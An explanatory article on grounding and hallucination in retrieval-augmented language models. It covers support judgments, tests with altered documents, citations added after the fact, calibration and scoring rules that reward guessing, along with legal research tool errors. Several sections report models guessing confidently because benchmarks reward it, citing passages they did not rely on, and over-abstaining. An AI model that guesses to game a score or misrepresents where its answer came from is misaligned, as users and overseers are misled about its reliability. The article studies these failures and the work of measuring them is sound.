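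**Common knowledge.** Another example from Rashkin and colleagues gives the running times of three films, *The Fellowship of the Ring* (178 minutes), *The Two Towers* (179) and *The Return of the King* (201). The statement to check is that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is right, but the reader has to know that these films make up the trilogy, and they list this as a difficult case. The statement should probably count as supported, because the outside knowledge only helps the reader understand what the figures refer to.

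An answer is not supported, however, if it uses outside knowledge to add something the source does not contain. According to one source, the song "You'll Never Walk Alone" comes from the musical *Carousel*, and the answer added that the musical dates from 1945. The year is correct, but the annotators rejected the answer because the source does not give it. They sometimes disagreed about whether an answer had added something. When an answer named Ann Veneman as the winner of an award and the source used only "she" and "Veneman", three of the five annotators rejected it.

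**An answer can attribute a fact in the source to the wrong person.** According to one source, Bob Pettit and Kobe Bryant each won basketball's All-Star Game award four times, while Oscar Robertson, Michael Jordan, Shaquille O'Neal and LeBron James each won it three times. In the answer, all six won it four times. The source contradicts this for four of the players, but a check that only looked for matching names and numbers would miss the error because all six names and the number four appear in the source.

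**A dropped condition.** "You can return unopened items within 30 days" omits the requirement to have a receipt. The page doesn't support the sentence as a general rule, because it would also apply to people who have lost their receipts. The same sentence can be acceptable as a reply to the customer with the kettle, who has already said that they have the receipt, because there it means that this customer can return this kettle, which the page supports.

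**Selective quotation.** A customer asks whether they can return a kettle they bought in the sale. The assistant replies, "Unopened items may be returned within 30 days with a receipt." This quotes the returns page exactly, so a checker that compares the two would find nothing wrong. But the customer will take it as a yes, when the page doesn't allow returns of sale items. Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators to reject answers that mislead through their wording or leave out important context. They also have annotators judge each summary as a whole, because individually accurate sentences can give a false account together, for instance by putting events in the wrong order.

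They do not, however, reject an answer for not answering the question. If someone asks in what era the British Invasion in music happened and the system lists the bands involved, the answer passes because the source supports the list and nobody would mistake it for a date. The sale customer, by contrast, would believe something that the page contradicts.

### Sesame milk

*Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a borderline case from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people have marked unsupported statements. Someone asked how to use sesame seeds, and the prompt told the model to rely strictly on three passages. The first passage mentions that you can make your own sesame milk, "like almond milk and hemp milk". The model's answer tells the reader to grind the seeds into a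 fine powder and mix them with water or other liquids, and cites the second passage.

The annotator marked this as a hallucination that introduced only a little new information, and noted that the method might be correct but the passages do not directly state it.

A reader could not have learned from the passages to grind the seeds into powder, so the annotator was right to call the method an unsupported addition, though not a serious one. One passage compares sesame milk to almond milk, which many cooks know how to make, but here, as with the year of *Carousel*, that outside knowledge supplies part of the answer. The first passage does support the other half of the sentence, that one can make sesame milk. The answer cites the second passage, which is about toasting the seeds in a pan.

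### Wrong, outdated and conflicting sources

Rashkin and colleagues tell annotators applying the "according to" test to ignore whether the source is correct or trustworthy and leave that to a separate check. An answer can therefore pass the test and still be false, like the assistant's accurate report of an outdated 30-day limit.

In May 2024, Google's search overviews advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to mix some glue into the sauce. The overview was false, but it was grounded in its source, an old joke on the discussion site Reddit. A simple comparison of the two texts would not have caught the error, because the recommendation appeared in both. The overview arguably misrepresented the source by presenting a joke as serious advice. Rashkin and colleagues ask annotators to consider whether the source's writer would accept the answer as an accurate account, and the joker presumably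 would not.

An assistant can also make an unsupported statement by copying an old source word for word. Suppose a shop's January notice reads "The sale ends on Sunday" and an assistant repeats this in March. The words now refer to a different Sunday, so the notice no longer supports them. This is another reason the formal definition includes the time.

Sources can also disagree. If one of the shop's pages gives a limit of 30 days and another gives 14, an assistant that answers "30 days" and cites only the first page can pass the test, because the test compares the answer only with the passages the system cites. An answer that gives both limits and cites the page for each would serve the customer better.

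### Tests with altered documents

In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024) tested how models handle such documents. They built 4,900 problems, mostly by having a language model rewrite the passages in existing question sets, and had people or software check the results. They prompted the models to use only the context. For the first two types of problem below, they also told the models which word to reply with if the answer was missing or the documents disagreed.

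| Supplied context | Example | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable | The text gives figures on Dallas commuters for 2015, and the question is about 2009. | "unknown" |
| Inconsistent | Two documents give different names for the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi*. | "conflict" |
| Counterfactual | The text offers invented evidence that wood is magnetic. | the answer in the text |

All 18 models did worse on the unanswerable problems than on the original passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model, dropped the most, from 75.8% correct with the original passages to 7.4% when the answer was missing. Results on inconsistent documents varied widely between model families. According to Bang and colleagues' summary of the results, models given counterfactual texts often answered from common knowledge instead of the text.

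Those models date from 2024, but a newer test shows that the problem with counterfactual texts persists. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 open-weight models on the same questions with an accurate text and with a counterfactual one. Google's Gemma 4 31B gave the text's answer 85% of the time when the text was accurate and 42% when it was counterfactual. No model exceeded 55% on the counterfactual texts, although all were prompted to answer from the text alone. The test did not include the leading commercial models.

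### Whether a model should follow a document that seems false

These tests count it as an error when a model departs from a false document. It is not obvious that this is right.

One argument for following the document is that organisations decide many of the facts in their own documents. A model that has mostly seen 30-day limits on returns might treat a 60-day limit as an error, but the shop sets its own limit, and its page is better evidence of that limit than other shops' policies. The model's parametric knowledge may also be out of date or wrong. Some users also want to know what a document says whether or not it is true. If a user asks for a summary of a politician's speech, for example, a model that silently corrected the speech would misreport what the politician said.

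The argument against always following the supplied text is that people often ask about the world, not about a document. Someone who asks a search engine how to keep cheese on a pizza doesn't care what one Reddit comment recommends. The search company's software chose that comment, and web pages vary widely in reliability. If a model follows whatever text it receives, any error or joke in that text can end up in the answer.

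Whether a model should follow a supplied document depends largely on whether the document's source can decide the fact in question. A shop sets its own returns policy, so the model should normally follow the shop's page about it. If a document says that wood is magnetic, the model should not present that claim as true. The model can mention a disagreement in either case. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, argue that a model should recognise when the supplied text conflicts with its parametric knowledge and point out exactly where.

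For example, a model could answer, "The text says wood is magnetic, but ordinary wood is not." This answer reports the document accurately and does not mislead the reader. It would still fail the strict rule of Yu and colleagues, because the text does not support the second half. The scoring in *FaithEval*, which only checks whether the reply mentions the expected answer, would probably accept it. A strict test could allow outside knowledge that the answer clearly labels as such.

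A model can't flag an error that it doesn't detect, and it may wrongly flag a correct page. If its training data included a 14-day limit and the page lists 30 days, the model may have no way to tell which is newer. The safest course is then to give the page's limit and name the page as the source.

### The same question with and without the answer

Most tests judge each answer separately. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is not enough, because a model that relies on its documents should change its behaviour when the documents change. They therefore ask each question twice, once with a text that contains the information needed to answer and once with a version in which they have removed, blurred or replaced that information and left the rest largely unchanged. A model passes if it answers correctly with the first text and says "I don't know" with the second.

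Let *y*⁺ be the response to the sufficient text and *y*⁻ the response to the insufficient one. Each response is correct, wrong or an abstention. The main measures are:

- Over-answering = P(*y*⁻ is correct or wrong)
- Over-abstention = P(*y*⁺ is an abstention)
- Leakage = P(*y*⁻ is correct)
- Strict accuracy = P(*y*⁺ is correct and *y*⁻ is an abstention)

"Leakage" here means giving correct answers that the text could not have supplied, which suggests that the model used parametric knowledge. All 39 models leaked to some degree, and within most families the larger models leaked more. In 35 of the 39, over-answering was substantially more common than over-abstention.

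Scoring the two versions separately can overstate how well a model does. Gemma 4 31B answered 77% of questions correctly with the sufficient text and abstained on 77% with the insufficient text, but it did both for only 58% of questions. The best result, from a 9-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, was 64%.

A training experiment shows how misleading separate scores can be. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, on questions from two sources. Simple questions, which need one fact, always came with sufficient text, while harder ones, which combine several facts, always came with insufficient text. On new questions of the harder type, the model abstained 96.7% of the time when the text was insufficient, but also 95.6% of the time when it was sufficient, and it got no pairs right. It had apparently learned to recognise the type of question instead of checking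 whether the text contained the answer. When the researchers trained it on matched pairs, it got 61% of pairs right.

The pairwise test penalises correct answers drawn from a model's parametric knowledge, even though a user might be glad to have them. This is fair here because the prompt told the models to use only the text, but it would be less fair to an assistant without that instruction.

### Correct citations and citations added afterwards

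A document can support a statement even if it played no part in producing it. Rashkin and colleagues trained two small models to answer questions without seeing the source document, then had annotators compare the answers with that document. Of the answers the annotators could understand, the document supported 25% for one model and 22% for the other. If software had cited the document for the supported answers, the citations would still have been correct.

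The same thing can happen when the document is in the prompt. A model may produce an answer from parametric knowledge and then cite a passage that happens to agree with it. Wallat and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this "post-rationalization". They distinguish a correct citation, where the cited document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the model actually relied on the document. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were not faithful. ("Faithful" here concerns how the model arrived at the answer, not whether the answer is grounded.)

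*GRACE* draws a similar distinction and points out the reverse case, in which a step in a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its answer but lacks support in the documents.

To find out what an answer relied on, researchers can change the document and see whether the answer changes, as in the pairwise test. Counterfactual texts are useful for this because a model is unlikely to give an invented answer from parametric knowledge. Researchers can also look inside the network. Hu and colleagues work backwards from each new token to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to it. For the sentence about sesame milk, which cites the second passage, they estimate that the model drew mainly on the first and third passages and on what it had already written.

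A customer checking the 30-day limit only needs the citation to be correct. The shop also needs to know whether the assistant's answer depends on the cited page. If the model gives the limit from parametric knowledge, it may still answer "30 days" after staff change the page to 14 days, while linking to the page that now contradicts that answer.

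## What "confident" adds, and when a model should decline to answer

An assistant usually states the 30-day limit just as firmly whether the limit comes from parametric knowledge or from the page. OpenAI describes hallucinations as false statements made confidently, which could mean that the wording is assertive or that the model assigned the answer a high probability. Calibration is a separate property, which is how closely the probabilities a model assigns to its answers match how often those answers are right.

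### Wording, probability and calibration

A customer sees only the answer's wording, which can be assertive ("You have 30 days") or hedged ("I think it's 30 days, but please check"). A system prompt that asks for a decisive tone could turn the hedged answer into the assertive one without giving the model any more information.

Users see a model's answer but not the probabilities behind it. If someone asks for the birthday of a person whose date of birth was not in the training text, the model might give each date a probability of about 1/365. The software still picks one, and the user reads "7 March" with no sign that the other 364 dates were about as likely.

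Even researchers who can read the probabilities find them hard to interpret, because each probability is for a particular wording rather than a fact. For example, "30 days", "thirty days" and "up to 30 days" split the probability of one answer. Researchers therefore often have the model rate its own answers. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses two such ratings. The first method samples 20 answers to a question and asks the model five times whether the answer is correct. The second takes less compute and asks the model for its two most likely answers, with a probability for each.

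A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its record. For every *t* between 0 and 1,

P(the answer is right | the model gives it probability *t*) = *t*

Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. Calibration does not require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster could announce a 30% chance every morning and be perfectly calibrated.

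Later training can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, the probabilities the model gave its answers were close to how often those answers were right. They matched less well after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs. Lowering the temperature can have a similar effect because it raises the probability of the most likely answer without making that answer right more often.

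### Hedged falsehoods and lucky guesses

Suppose the shop's page gives a limit of 30 days and the assistant replies, "I think it's 14 days, but I'm not certain." If a hallucination has to be confident, this is a different kind of error. Under Liu and colleagues' unified definition, whether the reply is a hallucination depends on how the checker words the claim. "The limit is 14 days" is false, but "the assistant thinks the limit is 14 days" may not be. OpenAI describes a test that sorts answers into right, wrong and abstained. An abstention in that test gives no specific answer, so this reply would not count as one.

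The hedge doesn't make the answer grounded either. "According to the returns page, the limit may be 14 days" misreports a page that gives a limit of 30 days. A hedge is more useful when no document answers the question, because it warns the reader to check. But if an assistant hedges every sentence, the reader can't tell which ones need checking.

A model can also express uncertainty by being less specific. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn" as answers to a question about a date. A model gave three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn, so the vaguer answer would have been true.

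A model that answers "7 March" with no evidence and happens to be right has made a lucky guess. Under OpenAI's definition, the guess is not a hallucination, because the date is right. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* would count it as one, and the answer would also fail a test of grounding if the model presented the date as coming from a document.

The person who got the right date by luck was not harmed. The luck matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because guesses like this one will be wrong 364 times out of 365. Asking the model many questions and counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately would show how often it answers wrongly.

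### Why a calibrated model produces falsehoods

Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that a calibrated base model, meaning one that has only been through the first stage of training, will sometimes state falsehoods even if it was trained only on true text. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 paper extends the argument to cover prompts, as well as answers of "I don't know".

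They compare writing a valid answer with an easier task, which is sorting possible answers into valid and erroneous ones. Let *V* be the set of valid outputs and *E* the set of plausible but erroneous ones. The sorting task uses an even mixture of valid examples and random errors, and the model sorts them by whether it gives each one a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then

error rate ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

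where δ measures how miscalibrated the model is at that threshold. A model can learn to spot spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow none, so a model can't sort the ones it has not seen. Each person also has 364 wrong dates for one right date, which makes |*V*|/|*E*| small. If δ is small too, the error rate has to be substantial.

For facts like birthdays, the share that appears exactly once in the training text is a rough lower limit on a base model's error rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. The number of facts that appear once can be used to estimate how many don't appear at all, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

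This does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It could answer "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" and "3+8", reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never state a falsehood. Its output would match ordinary text poorly, so it would be badly calibrated in their sense. Later training could also move a language model away from matching text and towards answering "I don't know".

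### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way researchers score models rewards guessing over abstaining. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right therefore has an expected score of *p*, so guessing is never worse than abstaining, and even a one-in-365 guess at a birthday is slightly better.

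On a test that gives no credit for abstaining, a model that guesses when unsure will score higher than an otherwise identical model that abstains, although only the guessing model states falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular tests and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a model grade replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions suggest that "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

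OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its model gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to give a specific answer 52% of the time, while the older o4-mini declined 1% of the time. Ranking models by right answers alone leaves out this difference.

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model so in the instructions. The test sets a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The expected score of an answer is then

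*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering pays only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold. For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, apparently a slip.)

| Chance of being right | Expected score without a penalty | Expected score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
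| 20% | 0.20 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The same calculation applies outside tests. If a wrong answer about returns hurts the shop three times as much as a right answer helps it, and "I don't know" does neither, the shop's assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If a wrong answer hurts nine times as much as a right answer helps, the threshold is 90%.

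Some exams for people, including the Indian JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers, and candidates knew the rule in advance. Kalai and colleagues want tests for models to state their penalties too, because no model can suit every unstated penalty, but a model can adjust to a stated threshold. They call this ability behavioural calibration. An auditor can check it by running a test at several thresholds and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers.

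### Objections and replies

The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that the idea is not new. Kalai and colleagues agree that others had already noticed the problem with right-or-wrong scoring and had used penalties in specialized hallucination tests. They add the proposal to put stated thresholds into the mainstream tests that developers compete on. They argue that a few extra hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many tests that reward guessing.

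The paper has a more serious gap in linking tests to training. It proves that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring and lists tests that use such scoring, but it does not report training the same model with and without it. In related work, Zhang and colleagues found that training models on more examples with answers made them answer more questions that the supplied text could not settle. More examples of abstention reduced this but made the models decline questions they could have answered. So training rewards do affect guessing, but it is harder for outsiders to establish how far public rankings shape what developers reward.

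The penalty also works only if a model can estimate its own chance of being right. Suppose it estimates 80% when the true chance is 50%. With *t* = 0.75 it will answer, and its expected score is 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1. Kalai and colleagues cite research that found that a model's internal activity and its answers to questions about its own certainty both carry information about whether it is right. A penalty would give developers a reason to use that information, though it can't prevent errors the model is sure about.

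The right threshold also depends on the application and the user. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that a test can use an arbitrary or even random threshold as long as the instructions state it. They also accept that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories, which would treat a date that is one day off the same as one that is a century off. Kalai and colleagues leave open how to score hedges, omitted details and requests for clarification.

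Guessing is sometimes reasonable. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that compares AI models, argues that a model should never make up facts but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in programming. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas a customer has no such quick way to check a model's answer about a returns policy.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis built a test around this argument, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects including law, health, business and software, and measures what models can recall without documents. The firm's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the "hallucination rate" as

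wrong answers / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

The hallucination rate's denominator leaves out questions the model answered correctly. If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 24 wrong and declines 16, its hallucination rate is 24/40, or 60%, although only 24% of its responses were wrong. Artificial Analysis interprets the rate as a model's tendency to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

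| Model and effort setting | Reported in | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 64% |
| GPT-5, high | November 2025 | 81% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | September 2026 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | October 2026 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum | November 2026 | 55% |
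| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum | November 2026 | 59% |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis (2026), which also reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol without losing accuracy. The later figures come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In October the firm removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise from 51% to 59% between the two Astra models does not show that the newer one guesses more.

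A model can have a low rate and still answer few questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, with only 1.7 billion parameters, has a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, which subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with *t* = 0.5, which deducts one point for a wrong answer. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so about 12% of its responses were wrong, more than half of the 21% it did not get right. It has the best net score because it answers the most questions correctly, even though it seems to guess far more readily than Gemini 4 Argon.

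The measure doesn't distinguish guesses from mistaken beliefs, even though a model that is 95% sure of a wrong date has no reason to abstain under a 75% threshold. It also misses lucky guesses, because it counts them as correct answers.

Companies use the term "hallucination rate" for different measures. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a rate of 4.2% on its own measure, then changed it to 2% later the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). It also changed GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described the changes as fixes to reflect the performance of the available model. The newer model did better on both companies' measures, but 2% and 51% cannot be estimates of the same thing.

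These tests are beginning to influence general rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains in the firm's main index partly to lower hallucination. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the current index and avoiding wrong answers, measured as one minus the hallucination rate, for 5%. If a model knows half of the answers and declines the rest, one wrong guess raises its hallucination rate by twice as much as one right guess would raise its accuracy, because the rate is calculated over half as many questions. Since the hallucination rate has half the weight, the two changes affect the index equally, and a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. This comes close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but other tests in the index still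 count only right answers.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's summary, it is better for a model to indicate uncertainty or ask for clarification than to give confident information that may be wrong. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, includes calibration as part of honesty. It says Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or lack of knowledge where relevant, and avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has.

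Both documents concern what a model conveys, so they apply to hedged answers as well as abstentions. Neither specifies how sure a model should be before it answers. Stating a preference also does not guarantee that a model will follow it. In Artificial Analysis's test, when GPT-6.2 Astra did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer more often than it declined.

### When the supplied text does not contain the answer

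The AA-Omniscience figures don't apply directly to the returns assistant, because it has a page to work from. It can decline to answer for a different reason, which is that the page doesn't contain the answer. If a customer asks how long a refund takes, the assistant can reply that the page doesn't include that information and suggest contacting the shop.

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if the information in it supports a plausible answer. Applying this definition does not require knowing the right answer, and the text does not have to be true, so an outdated page that gives a 30-day limit is sufficient for a question about the limit. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali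 took a train from Paris to Marseille, it becomes sufficient.

The researchers needed a program to label thousands of cases, so they first labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by hand and compared several methods against those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one worked example, matched their labels 93% of the time. Checking whether the known right answer appeared anywhere in the text matched them 81% of the time. This simpler check fails when the answer appears without the facts that link it to the question, and it can't be used in a live service, where nobody has the right answer in advance.

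They then tested four models on three sets of questions, using another model to sort the responses into correct, abstained and wrong. Adding retrieved text raised accuracy overall but made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Part of each drop is welcome, because the documents often contained the answer. (Gemini's 100% also can't mean that it knew nothing, so its caution without documents was excessive.)

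When the supplied text was insufficient to answer the question, models abstained more often, but they also gave more wrong answers. Gemma 2 27B, the smallest model tested, had particular trouble avoiding wrong answers. Claude abstained more often than GPT-4o and Gemini in these cases and gave fewer right answers. Better retrieval alone would not solve the problem, because even with sufficient text the models were usually more likely to answer wrongly than to abstain. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

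Models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Some of these questions could be answered by guessing, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year. For others, the text supplied one step and the model's parametric knowledge supplied the next. One question was which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The text named the actresses but not their roles, so the model had to recall the role. The labelling programs also made some mistakes. Joren and colleagues count all of these answers as correct, whereas Zhang and colleagues would count them as leakage.

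### Answering selectively

A system that abstained whenever the text was insufficient would lose those correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's rating of its own answer. They fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, that uses both to predict whether an answer will be wrong. The system answers only if the resulting score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold yields fewer answers, but a larger share of them are correct.

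Combining the sufficiency label with the model's own rating raised the share of given answers that were right by 2 to 10 percentage points in the cases where it helped, compared with using the rating alone at the same share of questions answered. On HotpotQA, whose questions often need facts from several passages, the gain was over 10 points for Gemma at the most cautious settings and over 5 for Gemini when it answered about 70% of questions. On a harder set, where Gemma got only 18.4% right, adding the label did not improve accuracy.

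To save computation, the method used a smaller model to assign the label. The model reads long texts in pieces of 1,600 tokens and labels the whole text sufficient if any one piece is. It could therefore miss cases where the answer depends on facts from two pieces, such as when a returns policy's rule is in one piece and the exception is in another.

The researchers also trained models on examples in which "I don't know" replaced the original answer. The trained models often gave more right answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained. With Mistral 3, the training could increase abstention but reduce the number of right answers.

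More reasoning does not reliably help either. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 12 Qwen models both with and without written-out reasoning. With reasoning, 10 of the 12 answered more of the questions that the supplied text could not settle. Qwen3.6 27B answered 57% of them with reasoning and 28% without, though it also declined fewer answerable questions (2%, down from 6%). Qwen3.5 9B was a clear exception, falling from 32% to 17% of unanswerable questions answered. Gemini 4 Carbon shows a similar pattern without documents. Artificial Analysis reports that its hallucination rate is 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high effort.

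## How answers depart from retrieved text, and what prevents it

A grounding failure can come from the search, from how the model uses the retrieved passages, or from what the model has already written. A customer who sees only the answer can't tell which of these caused the error, but some commercial products also list the documents they retrieved, and researchers have used those lists to trace errors in legal research tools.

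### A test of three legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate the American legal research market. In 2023 and 2024 both began selling AI assistants that answer lawyers' questions from their databases, and presented retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these products in spring 2024, along with GPT-4 without documents.

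The researchers prepared 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions based on whether the products failed them. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or a change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers pasted each question into the products and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. Another grader, using only the written criteria, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original label 85.4% of the time.

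| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Ask Practical Law AI matches Lexis+ AI in the last column mainly because it answered so few questions. When incomplete responses are excluded, about 46% of its answers were hallucinated, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4 overall, but the answers from Westlaw and Practical Law were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4's. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219, which gave it more chances for mistakes.

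Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so these error rates don't represent a lawyer's everyday work, and they apply to products from 2024. The study is more useful for showing that retrieval had not eliminated hallucination and how the errors arose.

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw product and granted it only after the researchers published their first results. LexisNexis released a second version of its tool after the test and restated its claim as "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". This promise covers only whether the link leads to a real document, so a tool could keep it while citing cases irrelevant to the question.

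The researchers compared each hallucinated answer with the list of retrieved documents and assigned it one or more likely causes. Some of these judgements are uncertain because the products did not show which excerpts the model received.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not legally apply, for example because a court had overruled it | 38% | 23% | 34% |
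| The model misread the source or reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

A better search engine would have helped Lexis+ AI more than Westlaw, because Westlaw's retrieved documents often seemed relevant and its model misreported them.

### The search misses the needed passage

When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI to define the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", a similar-sounding but legally unrelated term.

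In another case, there was no correct passage to retrieve. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named *Luther v. Locke*, a real order by a different judge. The order uses the word "judge" nine times in about 900 words and its plaintiff is William Luther, which probably made it the closest match. A search that ranks passages by similarity always has a top result, even when nothing in the database answers the question.

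Finding the right passage sometimes takes the same expertise as answering the question. One bar exam question was whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the underlying issue was negligence.

A system can have a model work out the underlying issue before it searches, though this adds a step and slows the answer. It can also discard passages below a minimum similarity, which will occasionally remove the right one. If the remaining passages are insufficient, it can decline to answer, but this can leave many questions without a complete answer. Ask Practical Law AI draws only on guidance articles by its provider's own lawyers, which leave out much of the law, and 62% of its responses were incomplete.

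### Parametric knowledge overrides the passage

In the standard experiment on this problem, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues took questions whose answer is a name, found a document that contains the answer, and replaced the name with another one (*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, 2021). A model that relies on the document should give the new name. The models of that time strongly tended to give the answer they had learned in training instead.

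Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) also tested the opposite error in *ClashEval*. They paired each of 1,294 questions, on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and news, with a document containing the answer, then altered the documents by varying amounts. They multiplied numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10 and changed names slightly, significantly or comically, so that Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

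Let *r*(*q*) be a model's answer to question *q* without a document and *r*(*q*|*c*) its answer with document *c*. Wu and colleagues define two kinds of bias:

- Context bias = P(*r*(*q*|*c*) is wrong, given that *c* is wrong and *r*(*q*) is right)
- Prior bias = P(*r*(*q*|*c*) is wrong, given that *c* is right and *r*(*q*) is wrong)

The table shows how often each model chose the wrong one of the two answers. In the remaining cases, the model chose the right one or gave a third answer.

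| Model | Took the document's wrong answer when its own was right | Kept its own wrong answer when the document was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49% | 7% |
| Llama 3 | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 6% |

These models rarely kept a wrong answer of their own when the prompt contained one correct document. They copied errors from documents far more often.

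How often a model adopted a document's answer depended on how far that answer was from the model's own, and on the probability the model had assigned to its own answer. For example, GPT-4o was asked for the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine for agitation, for which the reference answer is 30 mg. Without a document, it answered 20 mg. With the correct document it answered 30, and with one altered to 45 it answered 45. When the document gave 3, 12 or 300, it answered 20 again.

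This may be a problem for organisations with unusual rules. If a shop accepts returns for five years, the policy on its page will look much like a mistake to a model, and the customer has no other way to learn the rule.

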